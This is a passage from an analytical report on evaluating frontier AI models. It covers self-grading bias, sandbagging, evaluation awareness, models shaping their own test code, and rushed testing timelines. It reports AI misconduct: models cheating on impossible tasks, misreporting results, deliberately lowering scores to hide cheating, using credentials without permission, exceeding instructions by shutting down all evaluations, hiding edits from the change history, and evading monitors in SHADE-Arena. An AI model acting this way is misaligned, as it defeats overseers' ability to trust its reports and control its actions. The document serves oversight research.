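Suppose the new model, grading its own 2,000 transcripts, has a sensitivity of 50% instead of the 70% that the developer measured on older models' violations. It flags 20 of the 40 bad transcripts, along with about 20 acceptable ones, so the flagged rate is about 2%, which happens to equal the true rate.

The developer then applies the usual correction with the old sensitivity, which gives (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.69, or about 1.4%. Having people confirm the 20 real violations and dividing by 0.70 would give the same figure. This lower rate would look like an improvement over the previous model. With the correct sensitivity of 0.50, the correction gives 0.01 / 0.49, or about 2%, which is the true rate.

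To test for leniency, the developer has to compare the grader's sensitivity on the new model's own violations with its sensitivity on violations of the same kind from an unrelated model. The new model's violations are rare in normal runs, but the developer can produce more by instructing the model to stop the log or by using a version without safety training. With about 93 violations from each model, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity as large as 70% against 50%. With 50 from each, the chance is only about even.

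Having an outside model grade the same transcripts shows how much of the difference comes from difficulty. The developer might find these sensitivities:

| Grader | Violations by the new model | Violations by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| The new model | 50% | 70% |
| An outside model | 65% | 70% |

The outside grader also does 5 percentage points worse on the new model's violations, so those violations are probably a little harder to recognise. The other 15 points of the new model's 20-point gap are specific to self-grading and could come from favouritism or a blind spot. For example, the new model may regard restarting the log with different settings as acceptable both when it acts and when it grades. The developer needs to use the 50% figure in either case.

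The test has to present transcripts exactly as the real evaluation does. If the real grader rates an action in the same conversation where it took that action, testing it in fresh conversations would miss self-attribution bias. Deliberate leniency is a harder problem, and even a well-designed test of this kind has to assume that it is absent.

### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to copy the transcript into a new conversation and ask for the verdict there, which Khullar and colleagues recommend against self-attribution bias. This takes somewhat more computation than a follow-up question, because the software can no longer reuse the work it has already done on the conversation. It doesn't address the kind of self-preference that Ansari and colleagues measured, since their graders were already reading the answers as outside material, with no names attached.

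Changing the instructions has produced mixed results. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% by having graders compare answers on one quality at a time before reaching a verdict. Ansari and colleagues found almost no difference between graders given five criteria and graders given none. More reasoning does not reliably help either. It had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias, and with more reasoning Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate on the formatting rules, but its ratio rose from about 1.0 to 1.6.

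A grader from another developer avoids both self-grading and same-family grading. Switching to a related model does not remove the bias. On code, GPT-5 and the two Claude models were nearly as lenient towards related models as towards themselves, or at least still scored well above 1. An outside grader is not fully independent either, since developers may train on other companies' outputs and on much of the same data. It may also be less capable. An outside grader that catches only 40% of violations is fairer than a self-grader that catches 50% of its own, but it misses more of them. For some tests, the developer would also have to send a competitor transcripts about weapons or unreleased products.

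On code, Pombal and colleagues tested a panel that took the majority verdict of five graders from five model families. The ratio for GPT-5's work fell significantly, from 20.2 to 4.2, as did the ratios for three of the other four members. On the formatting rules, where the bias was already small, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

A panel of graders helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If five graders each catch 70% of violations and their errors are independent, a majority vote catches 84%. If they all miss the same violations, the panel still catches only 70%, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

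Pombal and colleagues tested whether graders make the same mistakes, using items that all twelve models had failed. The correct verdict on every one of these items is "fail", so any agreement beyond chance about which ones to pass must come from shared errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the five graders scored 0.31 on the formatting rules, based on only 60 items, and 0.15 on 1,850 items from the code tests. Their errors were therefore partly shared, so the benefit of such a panel lies between what it would be if the graders' errors were independent and what it would be if they were identical.

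It is less clear how to choose the panel's members. The researchers credit the improvement mainly to accurate graders and partly to a mix of model families. But they base this on a regression that predicts the members' individual ratios, not the panel's, and that links higher accuracy to higher ratios. A developer would do better to test each candidate panel on the developer's own set of known violations.

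A majority vote may also be the wrong rule for a safety test. If the developer has people read every transcript that any of the five graders flags, independent graders with a sensitivity of 70% would catch nearly all 40 violations in the logging item. They would also raise more false alarms, about 96 instead of 20, so people would have roughly 136 transcripts to read, which takes 11 hours at five minutes each. Shared errors would reduce the number of violations caught, but the rule would still catch at least as many as the best single grader.

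People aren't grading their own writing when they read a transcript, and they can provide the labels that every other remedy depends on. But one person would need about 167 hours to read all 2,000 transcripts, and human readers overlook violations too. A more practical approach is for two people to label the 186 violations in the calibration set, which takes about 31 hours in total, and then read the transcripts the panel flags and a random sample of those it passes. The developer should hide from these readers which model produced each transcript, because its own employees may also want the new model to do well.

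## Deciding what a clean result shows

A clean result is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have been less likely than a safe one to produce it. Suppose the developer has fixed the late rule file, measured the grader's errors and added an outside grader, and the logging test now finds no violations. The model may still have recognised the server as a fake or written part of the code that counted the violations, and in either case a dangerous model could also have produced a clean result.

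### The circularity argument

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the code for its own evaluations, and judged the risk small partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. A critic could object that this reasoning goes in a circle:

1. Opus 4.6 worked on the code that Anthropic used to evaluate Opus 4.6.
2. A misaligned model could have changed that code so that it would pass.
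3. A pass is therefore trustworthy only if Opus 4.6 is not misaligned.
4. The reason for thinking that Opus 4.6 is not misaligned is that it passed.
5. The pass therefore depends on itself and shows nothing.

The conclusion follows only if steps 3 and 4 are both true. Step 3 fails if people who did not rely on the model reviewed its changes, or if an outside team rebuilt the test and got the same result. In either case, the model can't have passed by changing the code, whatever its goals. Step 4 fails if there is evidence about the model's goals that the model could not have influenced.

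A model can also pass without changing the code, by recognising the test and behaving well until it is over. Code review would not catch this, so the developer needs evidence from outside the test.

### How much a pass should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it matters whether a model can shape its own test. In this invented example, the developer initially sees a 5% chance that the model is misaligned. An aligned model passes 95% of the time, and its failures are false alarms. A misaligned model passes an independent test 40% of the time and a test it can shape 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 would be misaligned and 9,500 aligned.

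| | Independent test | Test the model can shape |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models that pass | 200 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Aligned models that pass | 9,025 of 9,500 | 9,025 of 9,500 |
| Chance of misalignment after a pass | 200 / 9,225 = 2.2% | 450 / 9,475 = 4.7% |
| Chance of misalignment after a failure | 300 / 775 = 39% | 50 / 525 = 9.5% |

Passing the independent test more than halves the chance of misalignment, while passing the test the model can shape barely changes it. If misaligned models passed as often as aligned ones, 95% of the time, the chance would stay at 5%. The circularity argument's conclusion, that a pass shows nothing, holds only in that case. Failures are much more informative than passes, but they also lose most of their value when the model can shape the test.

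A developer usually doesn't know whether a misaligned model would have used its opportunity. If it would do so one time in five, its pass rate would be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%, and the chance that a model that passed is misaligned would be 2.7%.

More tests help if they have different weaknesses. Passing a second independent test of the same quality lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 2.2% to 0.9%. But if the misaligned models that passed the first test also pass the second 90% of the time, perhaps because the graders miss the same problems, the chance falls only to 2.1%.

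The 40% is invented, but a developer can estimate the real figure by making models that misbehave and counting how many pass. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April risk report on Mythos Preview, describes several such exercises. In one, an automated audit without human help identified 7 of 10 models instructed to behave oddly. The other three passed, which suggests a pass rate of 30%, but with only ten models the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In the invented example, that range would put the chance of misalignment after a pass between 0.4% and 3.5%. The ten models were versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old model, and a more capable one would probably be better at hiding.

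In the most recent exercise, researchers trained a model that would put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions that shared one memory file. The result was more worrying because Anthropic's alignment audit did not detect the model, although the company's monitoring of model use did flag the harmful behaviour.

### Anthropic's first reason: its training methods

Anthropic's first reason for thinking that Opus 4.6 posed little risk was that its standard training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. In the example, this supports a low starting estimate.

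Anthropic set out the support for this in April. People had used its earlier models heavily, and the company believed those models were too poor at keeping secrets to hide a coherent bad goal through all that use. By then, the public had also used Opus 4.6 itself for two months. Anthropic's researchers had trained misaligned models on purpose, but small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment.

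This evidence makes the assessment less circular because it doesn't depend on the code that Opus 4.6 repaired. It has gaps, several of which Anthropic acknowledges. Someone could have corrupted the training data, or a model could decide never to risk being caught. Anthropic gave the record of earlier models less weight when assessing Mythos Preview because ability had increased more than it did between previous releases.

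The first reason is also limited to coherent misalignment, in which the model acts as a broadly consistent agent with bad goals. Anthropic distinguishes this from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. A model can damage an evaluation without either kind of misalignment. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a set of deliberately impossible coding tasks, the model cheated on 50% of them instead of giving up. When explicitly told not to cheat and to report unreasonable tasks, it still cheated on 23%.

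An engineer who asks the model to get a broken evaluation running before a deadline gives it a similar incentive. The model might suppress an error message to make the run finish, which could spoil a safety test even if its only aim was to complete the job. That seems more likely than deliberate sabotage, and Anthropic's first reason does not cover it.

### Anthropic's second reason: no evidence of bad goals

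The strength of the second reason depends on where the company looked and how much of the evidence came from sources the model could not have influenced.

| Evidence | Who or what judged it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from staff who used the model | People, who made hundreds of observations | Ordinary work may offer few temptations |
| A check of about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code | Opus 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 and staff | Older Claude models may miss the same things |
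| Review of transcripts from training | Sonnet 4.5 | It scored summaries, and the model was still changing |
| Study of the model's internal activity | Researchers, partly using a retrained copy of Opus 4.6 | The interpretations may be wrong |
| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The Institute | Three working days, on one kind of sabotage |

The staff reports are valuable because they included bad behavior by the model. In one case, the model needed to log in to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found an access token that it knew belonged to another user. It used the token without asking. In another, it used a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who misused it would be fired. Staff who noticed and reported these actions might well have noticed signs of systematic deception too, and Anthropic received no such reports. But a careful misaligned model could have behaved well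 in ordinary work.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, can reveal things that are not in the model's output. For example, when a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, Opus 4.6 reported that it had returned the right answer, 491. Researchers traced this to an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it used the tool. The false report therefore began without any intention to deceive, but after making it, the model showed internal activity associated with deception. This matters for evaluations because Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to analyse its own test results.

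This evidence is less independent than it looks. One of the main tools, an activation oracle, translates a model's internal activity into English. Anthropic made it by retraining an early version of Opus 4.6, so some of the evidence about the model came from a version of the same model. Other methods, such as tracing which internal features led to an answer, do not have this problem.

Older Claude models graded much of the rest. Opus 4.6 was therefore not grading itself in those cases, but the result still depended on Claude models grading each other. Anthropic considered this problem for Mythos Preview, and its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from the behavioural audit. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not rely on the graders' scores. They found few important misses and no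 sign that a grader had tampered with scores on purpose.

Outside testing of Opus 4.6 added less evidence than readers might expect from the number of organisations involved. The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that the model might sabotage such work extremely rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment, and it agreed a summary with Anthropic that warns readers not to treat its work as evidence that the model is aligned or misaligned.

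The second reason is not simply circular, because people watched the model do real work and an outside body tested it with its own tasks. Together with the first reason, this evidence makes it fairly unlikely that Opus 4.6 deliberately corrupted its evaluations. However, only a review of the model's code changes could show that they were correct.

### Evidence on evaluation awareness

Even a perfectly coded test can mislead if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute measured how well three Claude models could recognise tests.

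| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked the evaluation out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single interaction as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the second row. Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising the Institute's tests when asked, but mentioned them least often. A developer who searched transcripts for remarks about testing would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen.

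Anthropic tried to find out how much this awareness affected the model's behaviour. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation. Subtracting one recording from the other gave a pattern that roughly represents "this is a test". They then suppressed this pattern during the behavioural audit. They tried this with four such patterns and, as a control, with several unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

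Suppressing one of the four patterns had a clear effect. Opus 4.6 talked less about being tested and misbehaved moderately more often. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above the normal rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests and following harmful instructions from the companies deploying it. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in three staged scenarios where the model could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail.

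The audit therefore probably made Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it is, mainly in its resistance to misuse. However, Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case the model would be just as suspicious of a real criminal, and the audit's original figures would be fair.

The near-zero results are harder to interpret because suppressing the pattern did not remove all awareness of being tested. Researchers took 50 random points in each blackmail transcript and used the activation oracle to describe the model's internal activity at each. Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether any description mentioned a test. The share of transcripts with at least one mention was very high before suppression and still fairly high afterward, so the model may have refused to commit blackmail partly because it still suspected a test.

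This measure may also overstate awareness. If the oracle and the grader together raised a false alarm at 2% of points, they would flag about 64% of 50-point transcripts from a model that suspected nothing (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64). Measuring the false alarm rate on real conversations would show how much of the result to believe.

Anthropic got similar results when it used the suppression method on Mythos Preview, but it did not use the method in the most realistic audit sessions, where the model had real tools. Anthropic relied mainly on observing the model doing real work inside the company, where there was no test for it to recognise.

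The model's history shows why that was sensible. Anthropic gave an early version a 24-hour alignment review, considered the review successful and released the model to its staff on 24 February. During this early use, the model took reckless actions to get around technical obstacles, and in rare cases seemed to hide what it had done. The review had missed this behaviour, which emerged only after the model had access to the company's systems. Anthropic reports that the most concerning early behaviour came from complex real work, not from its evaluations, and admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally.

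### Evidence on sandbagging

A model that recognises a capability test could underperform to avoid triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6 in three ways.

The first method was to search for stated intentions. Researchers drew 1,000 random transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of several versions of Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 scored each for refusals, deliberate mistakes, low effort or any sign that the model was considering them. A researcher then checked every transcript with a non-zero sandbagging score, or a score of at least 3 out of 10 for anything concerning, and found no explicit sandbagging. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 0.3% if the grader misses nothing. This limit covers only sandbagging visible in the transcript.

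Anthropic also looked for unexplained drops in performance during training. It compared successive versions of the model on around 200 tasks and flagged the eight where a fairly poor result from an earlier version beat a fairly good one from a later version. It attributed three of the drops to refusals, which disappeared in a version without safety training, and one to a quirk in how the model handled short contexts. Two more were on AI research tasks where even the worst version did well. Anthropic had no clear explanation for the last two, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but thought harmless variation was likely.

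This comparison would catch a model that suddenly began to hold back, but it could miss one that did so gradually. If a model's real success rate rose from 40% to 70% during training while it kept its score at 40%, there would be no drop to find.

The third method was to suppress the patterns for testing and refusal while Opus 4.6 answered questions about laboratory biology. If the model had been holding back because it recognised a test, its scores should have risen, but they did not change significantly. These questions were separate from the tests for dangerous capabilities that Anthropic's policy requires, so the result gives only indirect evidence about those tests.

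Anthropic reports only one transcript in which Mythos Preview clearly underperformed on purpose. The model had several solutions to an AI research task, all of them unfairly good, and Anthropic found that it chose a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious. It was apparently trying to hide cheating, not to avoid safeguards, but the case shows that a current model can deliberately lower its own score. In this case, the plan was visible in the transcript.

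Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if training has not taught the model to make that reasoning look good. An error in Anthropic's software gave the code that assigns rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Anthropic does not know how much this affected the model. The same error affected Opus 4.6, whose system card had reported such a problem in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. Anthropic did not update that figure when it disclosed the error.

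### Are models consistent enough to distort an evaluation?

Anthropic accepts that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by its checks. Its main answer is that current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing their intentions. To pass a whole evaluation dishonestly, a model would have to recognise the tests, behave well in every one and keep its plan out of its reasoning throughout.

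Running many tests makes it harder for a misaligned model to go undetected. Suppose such a model shows signs of misalignment in only one investigation out of 1,000. Over the 2,400 investigations in the Opus 4.6 audit, it would have about a 9% chance of never showing any (0.999^2400). If the grader catches only 70% of the investigations with signs, the chance that the audit detects nothing rises to 19%.

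Tests of secrecy support this view. In SHADE-Arena, an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a weaker model that monitors it. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 46% when it could plan out of the monitor's sight. Anthropic also gave its models a secret password, and none of the recent ones could reliably keep it through a long conversation. A model could instead misbehave so rarely that testers would probably never see it. Anthropic's models could act at a chosen low rate when the company supplied an obvious source of randomness or a method for using it, but not under more realistic conditions.

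A misaligned model might fail these secrecy tests on purpose, since doing badly would make it seem safer. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because performance on the side tasks has risen plausibly from one model to the next, and it doubts that a model could fake such a trend. The tests may also underestimate models by stating the secret in the prompt, which could make it harder to keep than a goal the model already had. Another test, run on Opus 4.6, was meant to measure whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing before release would miss it. The test clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability, so Anthropic did not trust the result, but it had no replacement ready.

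The argument from consistency is also much weaker when the model can edit the evaluation code, because one disguised change could affect many scores at once. A capable programmer would arguably find it easier to get such a change past an engineer than to hide a plan by behaving well through 2,400 investigations.

Even if the argument holds for current models, developers need a procedure that will also work for later ones, and models are getting better at the relevant skills. Opus 4.5 mentioned the harmful side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. In transcripts with long reasoning, earlier models almost never completed the side task unnoticed, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did so 3.8% of the time. That rate is still low. However, Anthropic identified errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and concluded that the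 same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

A model could become consistent enough to deceive its testers without anyone noticing, because its results would still look clean. The developer therefore has to review code changes and gather independent evidence before it sees any sign that it needs to. Anthropic warns that without further progress, its current methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

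A mistaken pass can also affect later evaluations. Anthropic used the record of its earlier models, including Opus 4.6, as evidence that Mythos Preview was unlikely to have coherent bad goals. If one of those models had successfully hidden such goals, the starting estimate for its successors would be too low. In the invented example, if the chance of misalignment before testing was really 20% instead of 5%, passing the independent test would reduce it only to 9.5%, more than four times the 2.2% the developer calculated.

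## Finding out what time pressure removed

The checks described so far take days or weeks of skilled work. When a launch date approaches, a developer may shorten some and skip others, and the published scores don't show this. A reader has to work out what the developer cut by looking at dates, model versions and staff hours.

### How a deadline weakens each check

A hypothetical developer has 3,000 transcripts to check before a launch. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 500 hours. Five reviewers working eight hours a day could read 1,200 (40%) in five days, but only 480 (16%) in two. With the two-day deadline, the model grader's verdicts on the other 2,520 would go into the report unchecked.

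Losing review days matters most when the grader makes few mistakes. If it wrongly passed ten transcripts and the reviewers choose which transcripts to read at random, a five-day review has less than a 1% chance of missing all ten, while a two-day review has a 17% chance. If it wrongly passed only three, the chances of missing all of them rise to 22% and 59%.

The reviewers could also read faster. At four minutes per transcript, they would still cover 40% in two days, and the system card could truthfully list the same coverage as for a five-day review. Readers therefore need to know how many hours the reviewers spent as well as how many transcripts they read.

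Code review has to fit into the same hours, and reviewing forty changes would take 20 hours, a quarter of the two-day schedule. Changes also tend to come near the end, when staff find out what is broken. The quickest way to review them is to run the code, see that the scores look plausible and approve the changes. Anthropic's staff were under this kind of pressure when they had Opus 4.6 debug its own evaluation code.

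An odd result can take even longer to deal with, because someone has to reproduce it, find the cause and often run the test again. For example, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo expected to need significant time to design experiments that got around the problem. According to Anthropic, Apollo received one early version on 24 January and another on 26 January, and the company released the model on 5 February. Apollo was honest to withhold a verdict, but the model was released before the problem was resolved.

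The slowest tests often have to start before the model is finished. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities, and uplift trials. Because these take longer than automated tests, Anthropic ran them on a version from earlier in training. It then compared automated test scores to check that this version was about as capable as the released one. That is a sensible check, but it reveals little when both versions score near the maximum, as Mythos Preview did on many of the company's most objective tests. Two versions could both get 98% on a biology quiz and still differ in how well they would guide someone through months of laboratory work.

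Testing an earlier version can also make the final model look worse than it is. Anthropic's later training greatly reduced Mythos Preview's reckless actions, and the company expected the version in the Petri comparison to be less robust than the final one. Repeating part of a test on the final version would show whether the earlier results make it look better or worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute mainly tested an early version of Opus 4.6, but later found that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

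Shorter runs also save time, but they can make a capable model look weak. When outside testers measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability, its performance was still improving when it reached their limit on how much text it could process, so the results are a minimum estimate of its ability, whatever the reason for the limit.

### How long outside testers have had

In the best-known account of shortened testing, the Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and other groups only days to assess its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week. The word "reckless" in its headline comes from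 a current tester.

The complaints also concerned which models OpenAI had tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that the company had committed to special tests for misuse such as making biological weapons. These tests require custom data, outside experts and extra training to bring out what the model can do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test intermediate versions instead of the one the company releases.

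OpenAI replied that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a fair answer to part of the criticism, since a program can score in an hour what would take people weeks, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left newer models out of the special tests.

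The contrast between six months and a few days may be overstated. The list of testing periods in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* shows that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch, but did not state how long they had access. METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini took 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by METR's own, so at least one outside group had more time than the newspaper's sources described.

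miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it. The table gives some of the list's entries, along with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
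| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | "A one-week window" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Not stated; first access 12 days before release |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated |

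METR had six days with o1-preview and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later, so the periods have not shrunk steadily. But all the periods stated for 2026 are eight days or shorter. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Many developers disclose no period, so the entries may not be typical.

Even these figures can overstate the time spent on testing. The US centre also had a one-week window for Opus 4.5, but it is only known to have spent at least two or three days of it red-teaming. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's list of the access it received includes the final version of the model, which confirms that it tested the right one. METR gives no dates, however, so readers can't tell whether it had enough time.

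Zvi Mowshowitz had criticised OpenAI for very short evaluation periods. When Opus 4.6 came out, he complained that even Anthropic was now releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days, which he considered too little. The UK Institute had three working days with the model, which supports his complaint.

### The 24-hour check of Mythos Preview

Some short checks are new. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview had improved so much during training that Anthropic first kept it out of Claude Code and similar internal tools for 24 hours. The company worried that a misaligned model might act against Anthropic from inside its own systems.

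A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The assessments included a scaled-up version of the behavioural audit, checks for sandbagging and a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the files needed to run a copy of it. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block.

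The group did see some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes made up steps it had not carried out. But the check missed the most worrying behaviour. Once staff were using the model, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version found a way to edit files without permission and then kept its edits out of the change history, so a reviewer who relied on that history to find the model's changes to test code would have missed them.

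The time limit was only partly to blame. Anthropic later concluded that the 24-hour limit had encouraged the group to focus on the most blatant failures. But it also found that its automated auditor is poor at imitating the very long working sessions in which the behaviour appeared, and a second day would not have fixed that. Only a few people had access to the model, which also excluded much of the variety of real work.

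Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a short test. Early versions took forbidden actions and tried to hide them in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Anthropic plans to repeat the check for future models, and to rehearse it on an earlier version so that staff can fix problems with the tests beforehand.

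### Why developers hurry

A developer that delays a release bears most of the loss itself, because customers may go to a competitor that released first. More testing lowers the chance of a serious accident, but that benefit goes partly to everyone else. A company might therefore prefer that all developers test for a month, yet test for only a week because it expects its competitors to do the same. The Financial Times's sources gave this kind of explanation for OpenAI's haste, naming Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors.

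In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One reasonable argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if one company stops and less careful ones carry on. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is also when testing is likely to be most rushed and a pause most needed. An alarming test result would then be least likely to stop development.

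Companies sometimes restrict a model's release despite competition. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability and offered it only to selected partners for defensive work, although Anthropic's policy did not require this.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of schedule pressure on a company that checks its own product. In a 2020 report, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing was under great pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and that its efforts to cut costs and keep to schedule had endangered the public. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had authorised some Boeing employees to approve parts of the work on its behalf, and the committee described several cases in which these employees failed to give it important safety information. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018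 and 2019, killed 346 people. The Boeing employees at least had a formal duty to represent the regulator, while people who test models for an AI developer usually answer only to the developer.

### What delay costs, and how the 2026 pauses ended

Delaying release can also do harm. Mythos Preview can find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so withholding it from defenders would leave those flaws open for longer. More testing before release also can't replace careful use, since Anthropic discovered the model's worst behaviour only by monitoring how its own staff used it.

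Automation can free people for the checks that need them most. Suppose 2,500 of the 3,000 transcripts in the example are short refusals and the rest are long agent sessions. If the grader handles the refusals, the five reviewers can spend both days on the long sessions and read 480 of the 500. This works only if the developer measured the grader's errors on refusals before the rush began and found it reliable.

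Developers can also do more testing in total while spending less time on each result. Anthropic called its safety evaluation of Opus 4.6 the most comprehensive it had attempted, and admitted to time pressure in the same document. Before making GPT-5.6 generally available, OpenAI ran what it called "our most extensive evaluation period yet", which combined human red-teaming with large-scale automated testing. "Most extensive" could refer to the length of the testing or the number of tests.

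In the summer of 2026, both companies stopped some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause had ended by 18 August, when OpenAI described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting for stronger security. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

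On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in late September after further incidents with its agents, this time stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

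These pauses stopped some evaluations as well as training, so they did not simply give testers more time. In August, OpenAI limited this problem by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. It acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. The company attributed the August slowdown to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities and to the Hugging Face attack, a real accident that had already happened.

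### Signs of haste in a system card

Several details in a system card can indicate that a developer ran short of time:

- **Late outside testing.** Count the working days between the testers' first access and the release. If the card gives no dates, the reader should treat the testing time as unknown, even if the list of testers is long.
- **An "early snapshot" or "checkpoint".** Look for a repeat of at least part of the test on the final version, and for what changed in training between the two.
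- **Reading counts without hours.** Dividing the hours by the number of transcripts shows how carefully people could have read them. Two minutes is enough for a refusal, but not for an agent session with hundreds of commands.
- **Missing runs.** A developer may have planned more runs than it reports, or given the new model fewer runs than the old one.
- **Unexplained results that the developer calls probably harmless.** Anthropic's two unexplained drops on weapons-related tasks for Opus 4.6 are an example. The explanation may be right, but the reader should check whether anyone repeated the test.
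- **Unreviewed code changes.** The card should state how many changes staff or models made to the evaluation code after testing began, and who reviewed them.
- **Documents that appear after the release.** Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and published its sabotage risk report on 10 February, so the public could not examine the argument before the model was in use.

Corrections after release are harder to interpret because they also show that someone kept checking. When Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's single-agent BrowseComp score in March, it rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, so the scores for the other configurations may still contain the same kind of error.

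A developer could spare readers much of this work by publishing its test schedule, with the planned and actual dates for each test and a list of what it dropped.

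## Judging whether an outside evaluation is independent

A developer's test schedule, grader error rates and log of code changes are more credible when someone outside the company has checked them. But an outside evaluator may still depend on the developer, which may choose the evaluator, pay it, decide what it can see and approve what it publishes. Careful evaluators disclose these terms, often in a footnote or appendix, and readers should look for them before reading the conclusions.

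### The conditions of independence

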